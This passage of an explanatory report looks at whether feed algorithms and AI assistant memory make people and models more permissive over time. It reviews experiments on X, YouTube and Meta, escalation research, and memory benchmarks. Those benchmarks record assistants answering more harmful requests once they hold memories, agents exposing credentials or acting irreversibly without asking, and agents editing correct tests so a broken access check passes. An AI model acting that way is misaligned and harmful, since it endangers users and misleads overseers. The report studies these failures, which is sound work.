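The first five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Among people who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% found the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel toward their own party and toward the other one. The shifts in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

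The most likely explanation for the asymmetry is that people kept following accounts the algorithm had introduced to them. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 22% of those in the chronological feed. News organizations wrote 11% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% of those in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed also contained more conservative posts. Among the 2,387 participants whose followed accounts the researchers could see, those who had switched the algorithm on were 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who had switched it off followed mostly the same kinds of accounts as before.

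The researchers also checked what people would have seen on the chronological feed at the end of the study. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common for those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who had never switched to it. Someone who tried the algorithm for the summer and then returned to "Following" would therefore have found a different feed from the one they left.

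This resembles a ratchet, because trying the algorithm moved opinions and giving it up did not move them back. There is also some feedback, since the feed affects whom people follow, which in turn affects the feed. But the study covers only one seven-week period, so it can't show whether another seven weeks would have moved the same people further.

It also doesn't directly test safety settings. Nobody's limit on violent or sexual material changed, and holding more conservative opinions isn't the same as being more permissive. The mechanism might still carry over. A user can return a setting to its old position but keep what they accumulated in the meantime, such as subscriptions, a viewing history or an assistant's stored memories.

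A bigger problem is that Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence from two different groups, rather than from switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Newcomers' views shifted when they started using the algorithm, and established users' views didn't shift back when they stopped. The newcomers were slightly older on average, and more of them were white and had a college education. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits left the results much the same. Still, people who deliberately choose a chronological feed may differ in ways that no survey recorded, including how they react to an algorithm.

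The null result for switching the algorithm off is fairly precise. The reported figures for the combined measure imply a margin of error of about 0.05 around the estimate of +0.02. Seven weeks without the algorithm therefore moved established users at most about 0.03 standard deviations in the liberal direction, a quarter of the distance that switching it on moved the newcomers. The effect beyond seven weeks is unknown. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the researcher Celia Díaz Catalán pointed out that it might strengthen or fade.

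### Large changes in viewing, small changes in opinion

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real political videos. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments but excluded some from the analysis for taking part twice or not engaging at all.

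The first three experiments concerned gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched or skipped an opening video, then chose the next from four recommendations, repeating this for up to five videos. Half of them were shown two recommendations supporting each side, while for the other half, three of the four matched the side of the video they had just watched. Sessions averaged 23 minutes. Participants reported their opinions roughly a week before the session and again right after it.

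The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Liberals who received them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose liberal videos 12 points less often. On an opinion scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the slanted system's only significant effects came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had begun with a conservative video moved 0.05.

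The experiments could reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04, so noise alone doesn't explain these null results. The choice of opening video also affected moderates' opinions when the slanted recommendations followed it, which suggests the questionnaire could detect persuasion.

The fourth experiment is closer to a test of escalation. Participants watched a fixed series of minimum-wage videos, which either stayed at one level of extremity or became more extreme. Their opinions afterward did not depend on which series they saw. This is evidence against the idea that escalation itself makes videos more persuasive, but only within a single sitting and on a subject that few people find exciting. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of months of viewing, or effects on a small and susceptible group.

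*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports a month-long experiment with 2,142 frequent YouTube users on the real site. For two weeks, a browser extension played videos from balanced news channels out of sight on some participants' computers. YouTube responded by recommending more news, and the participants watched more of it. A separate group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, which had no observable effect on what they watched.

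The increase in news recommendations and viewing lasted after the extension stopped playing videos. This may be because YouTube kept responding to the viewing histories that the background videos had altered, rather than because of a lasting change in the people. Recommendations influenced later viewing more than viewing influenced later recommendations, which is consistent with this explanation. The study found no effect on political participation, belief accuracy or feelings about the parties.

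### The Meta experiments

Before the X study, the best-known evidence came from experiments that Meta ran with outside academics during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not change significantly.

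Two related experiments on Facebook also found no effect on polarization. One removed reshared posts, which cut untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5% of what participants saw, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The other, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from politically similar sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

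Everyone in the chronological-feed experiment had already been using an algorithmic feed, so it tested only what happens when the algorithm is removed. Many people nonetheless took these results to mean that feed algorithms have little effect on politics. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they removed the algorithm on X. If people had already followed the accounts that influenced them, we would expect both null results.

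There are other possible explanations. Iyer reports that the researchers suggested that three months may have been too short, and that participants' friends still used algorithmic feeds and could pass on what they saw there. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, so the comparison group wasn't seeing the ordinary feed either.

One older result favors the explanation based on followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues note that in a 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook altogether reduced political polarization. Unlike switching to a chronological feed, leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow.

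### Why the experiments disagree

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments, which changed the posts people saw but not their feed setting. A browser extension reordered the algorithmic feeds of 1,256 X users for a week during the 2024 campaign. For some users, it pushed down posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For others, it added such posts from the user's own side. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and seeing more made them feel 2.5 degrees colder.

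The larger experiment lasted six months and covered Facebook, Reddit and X. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives that favored constructive posts or added reliable news. The alternatives together narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

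The table lists the main experiments from shortest to longest.

| Experiment | Length of the change | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 23 minutes on average | Little or none |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1 week | About 2 degrees in each direction |
| Yu and colleagues | 2 weeks | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions |
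| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | 3 months | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Up to 6 months | 1.5 degrees less polarized |

The length of an experiment doesn't explain much of the difference in results. One experiment changed people's feelings within a week, while another didn't after three months. The six-month experiment found a slightly smaller effect than the one-week experiment, though the two changed different things on different sites. Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect they measured had stabilized, since users seem to adjust to a new feed within about three months. If small effects added up month after month, I would expect the longer experiments to find larger effects, and they don't. The treatment stayed much the same throughout all of these field experiments, so the results might not apply to a feed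 that kept getting stronger.

Prior exposure is a better explanation, because it accounts for both the difference between switching on and switching off and the Meta results. But people who have used an algorithm for years can still be influenced. Piccardi's team and Stray's team each shifted established users' feelings in a friendlier direction.

The difference may come from what each experiment took away. Piccardi and colleagues pushed down hostile posts regardless of who wrote them, while a chronological feed still includes every hostile account the user follows. If this explanation is right, much of the lasting effect on X came from the accounts people followed, and clearing that list might reverse it. None of these experiments tested this, and the comparison is only suggestive because they measured different outcomes (views on Ukraine in one case, feelings about a party in the other).

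The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is also the only one here that both raised and lowered exposure from the same starting point. Its effects were about the same size in both directions, which would count against a ratchet if the changes in exposure had been equal. But the extension cut hostile posts by 91% in one group and raised them by only 23% in the other. This might mean that people move more easily toward hostility than away from it, or it might mean very little, because both estimates are so uncertain that either effect could be close to zero. The effects on emotion were short-lived. People reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through the more hostile feed, but the survey at the end of the study showed no significant difference.

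The choice of outcome matters more within a study than between studies. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about parties, they would have reported that X's algorithm has no effect. They suggest that feelings about parties are too rigid to shift in a few weeks, while views on current events change more easily. But Piccardi and colleagues shifted feelings about parties in one week, and Liu and colleagues found almost no change in views on a specific policy. So no simple ranking of attitudes by how easily they change fits all of the results.

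### Does the appetite for stronger material grow?

None of these experiments tested whether people came to want stronger material. The usual theory for sexual and violent content is habituation, in which people respond less to material after repeated exposure and so look for something stronger to get the old response back.

In *Males' Lived Experience with Self-Perceived Pornography Addiction*, an interview study, men consistently said they had moved from ordinary pornography to more extreme or taboo material, including kinds that had once disgusted them. A 27-year-old man quoted in *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use* had "gradually sought more and more depraved material over time". Participants in that study generally said the change made up for reduced sensitivity, and there was little sign that they were exploring new interests for their own sake.

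These accounts make it credible that escalation happens to some people, but they are poor evidence of how often, because the studies recruited people who were already worried about their use. Someone whose tastes shifted for a year and then settled has no reason to volunteer. Even among the men seeking treatment in *Online Sex Addiction*, three reported no growing tolerance of any kind. For many of the others, tolerance meant longer sessions, which grew from about one hour to more than eight, as well as stronger content. Those men often became satiated, stopped for a few weeks and then started again.

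We also can't tell from a man's memory of milder tastes whether exposure changed them or he just grew up. In the survey reported in *Crossing the Line*, 84% of participants had first seen pornography between the ages of 9 and 16, when sexual interests develop anyway. *Crossing the Line* does measure escalation in a useful way, by identifying people who watch a kind of material more often than their arousal by it would explain. This gap could come from habituation, with people chasing a response that the material no longer gives them, but it could equally come from curiosity or from a website that keeps suggesting the material.

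An experiment can remove self-selection. In the best-known one, reported in 1986, the communication researchers Dolf Zillmann and Jennings Bryant showed people an hour of common, nonviolent pornography each week for six weeks, while a comparison group watched innocuous films. Two weeks later, participants could choose videotapes to watch in private. Those who had seen the pornography showed little interest in more of the same and tended to pick less common kinds, such as bondage and sadomasochism. The effect was much weaker in women than in men.

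Habituation predicts this result, and the researchers assigned the exposure rather than leaving it to the participants' own tastes. But people who have watched six hours of one kind of film may just want a change. A single choice two weeks later can't distinguish boredom from a lasting shift in taste, or show whether the old taste returns after six months.

Studies that follow people over time have not consistently found escalation. Ivan Landripet, Vesna Buško and Aleksandar Štulhofer followed teenage boys in Croatia who used pornography and, in a 2019 paper, reported no evidence that use leads to a growing preference for violent or coercive material. Following people over time gets the order of events right, which interviews about the past can't guarantee. But the boys still chose what to watch, so something else about them could have hidden a real effect or produced a false one.

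Research on violent media has mostly measured aggression, not whether violence starts to feel dull. Simone Kühn and colleagues randomly assigned adults to play the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V* every day for two months, to play *The Sims 3*, or to play no game. They found no meaningful increase in aggression. But a player could become no more aggressive and still find last month's violence dull, and that dullness is what would matter for Ines, the war novelist whose brutal scenes began to feel flat.

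### What chatbots do to the people who use them

Unlike the videotapes used in older research, a chatbot can adjust to the person using it, so that research may understate or overstate a chatbot's effect. The randomized studies of chatbots so far concern loneliness, dependence and judgment, not the appetite for sexual or violent material.

The largest study of repeated use, which Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues published in 2025, followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voices seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

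In the four-week randomized study, people who used the chatbot more each day also ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. This finding sounds the most like a feedback loop, but randomization doesn't support it because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how people would have changed over the same four weeks without one.

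The evidence on sycophantic advice is cleaner but covers a much shorter time. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one of them, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version were more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

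So the same conversation changed people's judgment and made them want more conversations of that kind. If a developer trained the next version on those ratings, it would probably become more sycophantic, which is roughly what OpenAI thinks happened to GPT-4o. But the experiments didn't follow people through that cycle. Participants answered right after reading or talking to the chatbot, and may have felt differently after thinking about it overnight or hearing from the other person in the argument.

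## Do AI assistants grow more permissive as they learn about a user?

Stored memories can change an assistant's answers while its settings stay the same, and several older models answer harmful requests more often when they have harmless memories of the user. It is less clear whether the effect grows with use. Few studies have tracked an assistant as its memory grows, and these have mostly measured leaked information and careless actions, which are only loosely related to sexual or violent content.

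### How memories reach a request

*MemOps* (2026) sorts assistants with long-term memory into four groups. Some reread the whole history each time. Others search stored conversations for the passages that most resemble the current request. Some build the information into the model, and some keep notes that the software can add to, edit and delete.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler design that many commercial chatbots appear to use. The system writes short statements about the user, such as "is vegetarian", and puts them in front of each new conversation, so the model reads that note even when the question is about tax. With a searchable store, a memory can affect the answer only if the software fetches it. In both designs, the model receives the memories as text alongside the request and uses both to work out what the user wants.

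*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, by Jiahe Guo and colleagues, uses a fictional user called Audrey to show how personalization can go wrong. When Audrey is exhausted, the assistant suggests tea or a walk because its memory includes the fact that she avoids coffee. When she makes a harmful request that the same model refuses without memory, the assistant draws on stored details of her hiking trips, interprets the request as a question about campfires, and gives detailed instructions.

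Guo and colleagues call this "intent legitimation". True and harmless facts about the user lead the model to assume an innocent purpose, without anyone tampering with the memories or trying a jailbreak. It is hard to prevent because context sometimes does make a request innocent, as with the vaccine researcher whose credentials the provider had checked. Other context, such as a memory of a hiking trip, doesn't show why the user is asking.

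### Refusals with and without memory

Guo and colleagues built a test, PS-Bench, to measure this effect. They gave assistants the conversation histories of ten fictional users, covering routines, hobbies, work and plans. They then sent 750 harmful requests in eight categories, including self-harm, abuse, financial crime and sexual content. Each assistant combined one of five models with one of five memory systems and fetched three memories per request. A baseline without memory received the same requests and the same general instructions.

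The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model answers instead of refusing, averaged over the eight categories.

| Model | No memory | With memory, lowest to highest of five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

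Every combination became more permissive on average. The relative increases ranged from 15.8% (GPT-4o-mini, from 23.1% to 26.8%) to 243.7% (DeepSeek, from 9.0% to 30.9%). DeepSeek's increase is so large partly because its initial rate was low. A developer who chose DeepSeek for its low rate without memory could lose that whole advantage by adding memory.

In the category that includes both explicit content and sexual crimes, the share of requests GPT-4o answered rose from 26% to between 42% and 51%. The share fell in a few categories. For instance, GPT-4o-mini answered slightly fewer requests about abuse with most of the memory systems.

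An automatic detector counted an answer as harmful if it accepted the request's premise and gave usable details. The detector agreed with human reviewers on 96.3% of 160 sampled answers, so the scoring seems sound. The choice of requests is more debatable, since some resemble provocative opinions or personal questions more than requests for dangerous help.

Memory also increased harmful answers where caution matters most. DeepSeek answered 1% of self-harm requests without memory and 20% to 40% with it. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues reworded requests to fit each user's life. Deborah, who has lost people close to her and relies on the assistant for emotional support, got harmful answers from Qwen3-235B 16% of the time without memory and 37% with memory. For Evan, whose conversations are mostly about daily routines, the rate rose from 7% to 14%. The two users made different requests,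 which may explain some of the gap.

This doesn't fit well with the argument that knowing about someone's vulnerability makes a system more careful. It also seems to conflict with Yildirim's finding that agents generally helped less with harmful tasks when the user mentioned a mental health condition. One possible reason is that Yildirim's description of the user was unrelated to the task, while a memory system retrieves information relevant to the request. The two studies also tested different models.

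Guo and colleagues tried a fix that leaves the memories in place. Before answering, the system checks for retrieved memories that might make the request seem legitimate. If it finds any, it adds a short reminder not to use personal information to justify or soften an unsafe answer. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut the attack success rate by 27.4% on average across three memory systems. In two of them, the rate fell from 28–29% to 19–20%, below the model's 23.1% without memory.

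The researchers take this as evidence that intent legitimation causes most of the problem. But a reminder that only cancelled the effect of memory should bring the rate back to 23.1%, not below it. The reminder also tells the model to refuse several broad kinds of request, so it might have made a model without memory stricter too. The fix had little effect on how well two of the memory systems recalled facts about the user, but it lowered the third's score by at least 18%. The researchers didn't report whether the fix caused more refusals of harmless requests.

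### Matching memories and more memories

Guo and colleagues tested which memories matter by adding harmless conversations about a single theme, such as depression, loneliness or money trouble. Harmful answers increased mainly in the categories that matched the theme. In other categories, the rate stayed about the same or fell. For GPT-4o with one memory system, the overall average rose only from 28.6% to 29.2%. The researchers conclude that the match between memory and request matters, rather than the amount of memory.

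Another of their experiments complicates this, because the amount of memory also mattered, at least when the model saw more memories at once. With GPT-4o-mini and two memory systems, the attack success rate rose from 25–26% when the system fetched one memory per request to 28–29% with three and 31–32% with ten.

Both results can be true. Memory systems retrieve items that resemble the request, and a larger store is more likely to contain a good match. An assistant that always retrieves three memories could therefore become more permissive over the months because those three match the request better. PS-Bench compares memory with no memory, and small amounts of retrieved memory with larger ones. It doesn't test whether an assistant becomes more permissive as its store grows, since each user's history was complete before the harmful requests began.

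### What happens as memory grows

Luo and colleagues list the failure to capture long-term risks as one of the main gaps in evaluations of personalized models. These risks are hard to measure partly because requests also change over time. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on an Enron mailbox from January 2000 to August 2001. Its violations accumulated, but so did those of the same assistant without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

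To solve this, they held the test inputs fixed. They replayed the first $\ell$ interactions to build a memory, froze it, and ran the same 40 test inputs without saving any of them. They repeated this every 200 interactions, using Enron mailboxes and two invented workplaces (a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each).

Each input also went to the same model without memory. Let $v(x,\ell)$ be 1 if the answer to input $x$ was unsafe with memory, safe without it, and unsafe because of something the system had fetched. Otherwise it is 0. The rate of memory-induced violations is then

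$$q(\ell) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} v(x,\ell)$$

where $T$ is the set of test inputs.

The rate generally rose as memory grew. It reached about 30–50% in the invented workplaces for designs that keep information for a long time and search it broadly. It stayed roughly flat, often at 10–20%, for a design that keeps only recent interactions. The Enron rates were lower but followed the same pattern. The upward trend mostly persisted when the researchers shuffled past interactions, which suggests that the accumulated content matters more than its order.

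This is the best evidence here of change over time, but it is weak evidence about extreme content. In typical failures, the assistant reveals one person's information to another, uses an old address after someone has corrected it, or combines two emails about severance pay into a figure that appears in neither. A model could make more of these privacy and accuracy errors every month without becoming more willing to write a brutal scene.

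The rates also don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers picked inputs that had already caused trouble in a pilot. A random set of inputs showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The measure counts only new failures, so $v$ was still 0 when memory turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. A rising $q$ therefore shows that memory caused more new failures as it grew, but not that the assistant became less safe overall.

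Memory design affects different failures differently. In PS-Bench, the system that stores more abstract memories had the smallest increase for four of the five models, but Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that designs relying on summaries tended to do worse. A vague summary may do less to make a harmful request look legitimate but be more likely to mix up two people's details.

A second experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues comes closer to measuring permissiveness. It used OpenClaw and SecLaw, platforms where an agent works inside the user's computer with access to files and passwords. In each of 20 tests, the agent had its own note describing a workflow that could expose secret credentials. The researchers kept the note the same but surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of routine, unrelated developer conversations.

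Exposures increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform, least for Claude Opus 4.6 and most for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, a difference of only four tests. The added conversations were unrelated to the task, so the increase didn't come from the agents learning anything useful about it. The researchers suggest that a longer memory draws the model's attention away from safety instructions, and that routine talk about configurations makes handling credentials seem normal.

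### Agreeableness and misplaced memories

Filler text had a similar effect in the research that the earlier MIT EECS report describes. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave these conversations to five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. A Reddit community had read the original stories and judged that the person asking had behaved badly in each one. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

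They tested the models with the full conversations and with a short memory profile distilled from them. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
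| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the long conversations it was based on. Similarly, in PS-Bench, adding an explicit user profile to GPT-4o-mini's memories raised its attack success rate by another six or seven points. However, the profiles in the student study came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the profile's contents.

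The researchers also tested unrelated conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the user. These made GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini and Llama more sycophantic by 5, 9 and 15 points, much as the students' own conversations did. For these models, some of the apparent adaptation to a person may just be a reaction to a longer text.

By contrast, having the conversations made no overall difference to how closely political explanations matched a student's politics. The match improved only when the model could infer the student's views, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

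The study compared a full two weeks of conversation history with no history, so it can't show whether sycophancy increased during that period. Jain and colleagues expect that a longer period would produce stronger mirroring. One of them, Ashia Wilson, told MIT EECS that she "would wager" the effects of context go well beyond sycophancy. The study tested neither prediction. Agreeing with a user about a quarrel is also different from answering a harmful request, although a model that avoids telling users they are wrong might also avoid refusing them.

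Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models for two other ways memory can distort an answer. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of someone's life affects an answer about another part where it is irrelevant. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model endorses a user's belief stored in memory when the question calls for a neutral answer. The median failure rates were 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best on both, at 4% and 59%.

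These numbers look worse than they are. The researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also generated three answers to each question and counted a failure if any of the three was bad. If a model gives a bad answer with probability $r$ each time, the chance of at least one bad answer in three is

$$1-(1-r)^3$$

A 97% failure rate could therefore occur if about 69% of individual answers were bad, and a 53% rate if about 22% were. The true shares could be higher, because some questions are harder than others.

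Memory seems to cause much of the problem. Replacing each user's memories with those from another randomly chosen test case cut leakage by a factor of two to twelve, and turning memory off substantially reduced sycophancy. But *PersistBench* used a fixed list of 4 to 16 memories in each test, so it doesn't show whether these problems grow as an assistant learns more about a user. It also doesn't measure refusals.

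It does show how hard it is to keep the benefits of memory without the risks. When the system passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14% and leakage disappeared. However, the system failed to use a relevant memory properly 97% of the time, up from 20%. Instructions can involve a similar trade-off. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), telling a model to use memory only when appropriate helped when memory conflicted with evidence, but lowered its scores for useful personalization by 13–21%.

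### Newer models

PS-Bench tested models that are old by late 2026, and the newest models have improved on at least one related problem, which is giving in to users who persist after a refusal. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that first refused a harmful request became much more likely to comply if a hostile user kept pressing. In a similar test in *BLINDSPOT* (2026), GPT-4o eventually complied after more than a quarter of its refusals. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was 10% or less. Both tests concern pressure within one task or conversation, though, and a model that withstands pressure may still misread a request because of a stored fact.

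Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested memory directly on five Claude models, up to Claude Fable 5, and on GPT-5.6, letting the models write their own notes. In one experiment, a user tells the agent to stop asking for confirmation during a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the agent notes this. In a later session, it gets a much higher-stakes task, where a careful agent would check with the user before doing something irreversible.

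Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never acted without asking. With its own notes, it did so in 79% of everyday tasks. The rate with notes was 58% for Opus 4.7, 39% for Sonnet 5 (up from 11% without memory), 16% for Opus 4.8 and 5% for Fable 5. Part of the problem is that agents overgeneralize when they write notes. Liang and colleagues judged 93% of 599 notes to be broader than what the user had said, so permission for one chore became a standing rule. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes the general problem as legitimate information becoming unsafe when a system reuses it outside the conditions in which it was valid.

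Another experiment measured change over a series of sessions. The agents first repaired outdated software tests, which was the right thing to do, and kept notes on how they did it. They then came across a correct test that was failing because a safeguard, such as an access check, was broken. The table shows how often they changed the test so it no longer detected the fault.

| Model | After 1 session | After 5 | After 10 | After 15 |
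|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 79% | 78% | 99% |
| Sonnet 5 | 54% | 81% | 82% | 80% |
| Opus 4.7 | 11% | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7% | 8% | 41% | 18% |
| Fable 5 | 3% | 6% | 5% | 8% |

Without memory, none of these models did this more than 12% of the time. Results generally got worse with more sessions, but not steadily. Sonnet 5 was near its peak after five sessions, and Opus 4.8 did better after fifteen than after ten. Each figure comes from only six sets of notes, so one unusually bad note could account for much of an apparent jump.

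Newer models weren't always safer. GPT-5.6 hid the fault in 36% of cases without memory and 96% with notes from ten sessions. On a separate coding benchmark that tempts models to cheat, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, a much larger increase than for the older Opus 4.7. Fable 5's low rates in the table are partly due to a safety filter that ended many of its sessions before it could act.

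This evidence suggests how a looser limit could spread, if an assistant turned one request for a graphic scene into a general rule about what the user wants. None of it measures an assistant's willingness to produce sexual or violent material.

### Whether memory feeds on itself

Guo and colleagues describe how memory could create the feedback that a ratchet needs, even if the user's tastes don't change. When an assistant answers a harmful request, it may store the exchange. If it later retrieves that exchange, the next harmful request looks more normal, and the assistant answers that one too.

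The argument is plausible, but the main experiments can't test it because their designs prevent the loop from forming. PS-Bench sends each harmful request separately, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues don't save their test inputs to memory. Liang and colleagues let agents build on their own notes, but only during harmless sessions. A direct test would have to save the model's permissive answers and measure whether they led to more permissive answers later.

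Memory can also make models more critical, whereas a ratchet would only make them more permissive. Liang and colleagues wrote some conversations in which the user asked for kindness after a painful event, and others in which the user complained that uncritical feedback had let errors through. They later asked the models to choose the better of two poems, one supposedly by the user. Notes from conversations with the request for kindness raised the share of choices favoring the user's poem by 26 to 35 points. Notes from those with the complaint lowered it for all five Claude models, by 31 points for Opus 4.7. With the complaint in memory, four of the five models also claimed to find flaws in 46–65% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without memory.

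## Are safety settings easier to loosen than to tighten?

Stored memories can make an assistant more lenient or stricter. Product design may favor leniency, either because loosening takes less effort or because the company earns more from people who use looser settings. ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, both have features that make loosening easier for individual users. Since late 2025, the companies have both loosened and tightened their own limits.

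### Adult content in ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would let adults have sexually explicit conversations starting in December. He described this as a way to "treat adult users like adults" and said OpenAI was confident it could keep minors out. The company moved the launch to early 2026, then postponed it again in early March. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) reports that the company wanted to work on higher priorities, including personalization. By the end of March, OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

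The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives several reasons for the decision. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers trained them on data that included it, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Advisers worried about unhealthy emotional attachment, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission, and some investors thought it would earn too little to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

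OpenAI's age-prediction software misclassified about one in ten users in internal tests. Suppose 1,000 people use the service and 100 of them are teenagers. If the error rate is the same for both groups, 10 teenagers get the adult version and 90 adults get the teen version. OpenAI could give fewer teenagers the adult version by treating more doubtful cases as teenagers, but more adults would then get the teen version.

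OpenAI says it will research the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides whether to offer an adult-content option in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a September article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, describes the option as postponed, with no launch date, but not canceled.

A company can back away from loosening a limit before launch, but withdrawing a feature that people already use may be harder. When OpenAI launched the more muted GPT-5 in August 2025, users objected so strongly that the company partly restored the previous, warmer model within 24 hours, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025). Warmth isn't a safety limit, but users who had grown used to explicit conversations might react the same way to losing them.

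### ChatGPT for Teens

While adult mode was on hold, OpenAI made ChatGPT stricter for younger users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on August 18, says the company automatically enrolls anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. ChatGPT for Teens adds settings, instructions and filters to the ordinary ChatGPT. Its rules forbid first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even when it isn't graphic. Parents who link their accounts can set Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down, and Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that keeping teenagers away from AI would leave them less prepared for adult life, but that access must come with protections designed for them.

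Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT on teen accounts that summer and repeated the tests after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. Its October 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

That rating is a weak measure of permissiveness, because it rests largely on how ChatGPT handled crises. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. After the launch, the share of replies to these prompts that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, but the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the teen mode may not have caused either change.

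The content limits worked better. ChatGPT refused all the romantic and sexual roleplay that the testers explicitly requested, before and after the launch. It was less consistent about violence. When testers asked it to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, it declined, but in the next sentence it began narrating the scene in the first person.

### Where loosening takes less effort

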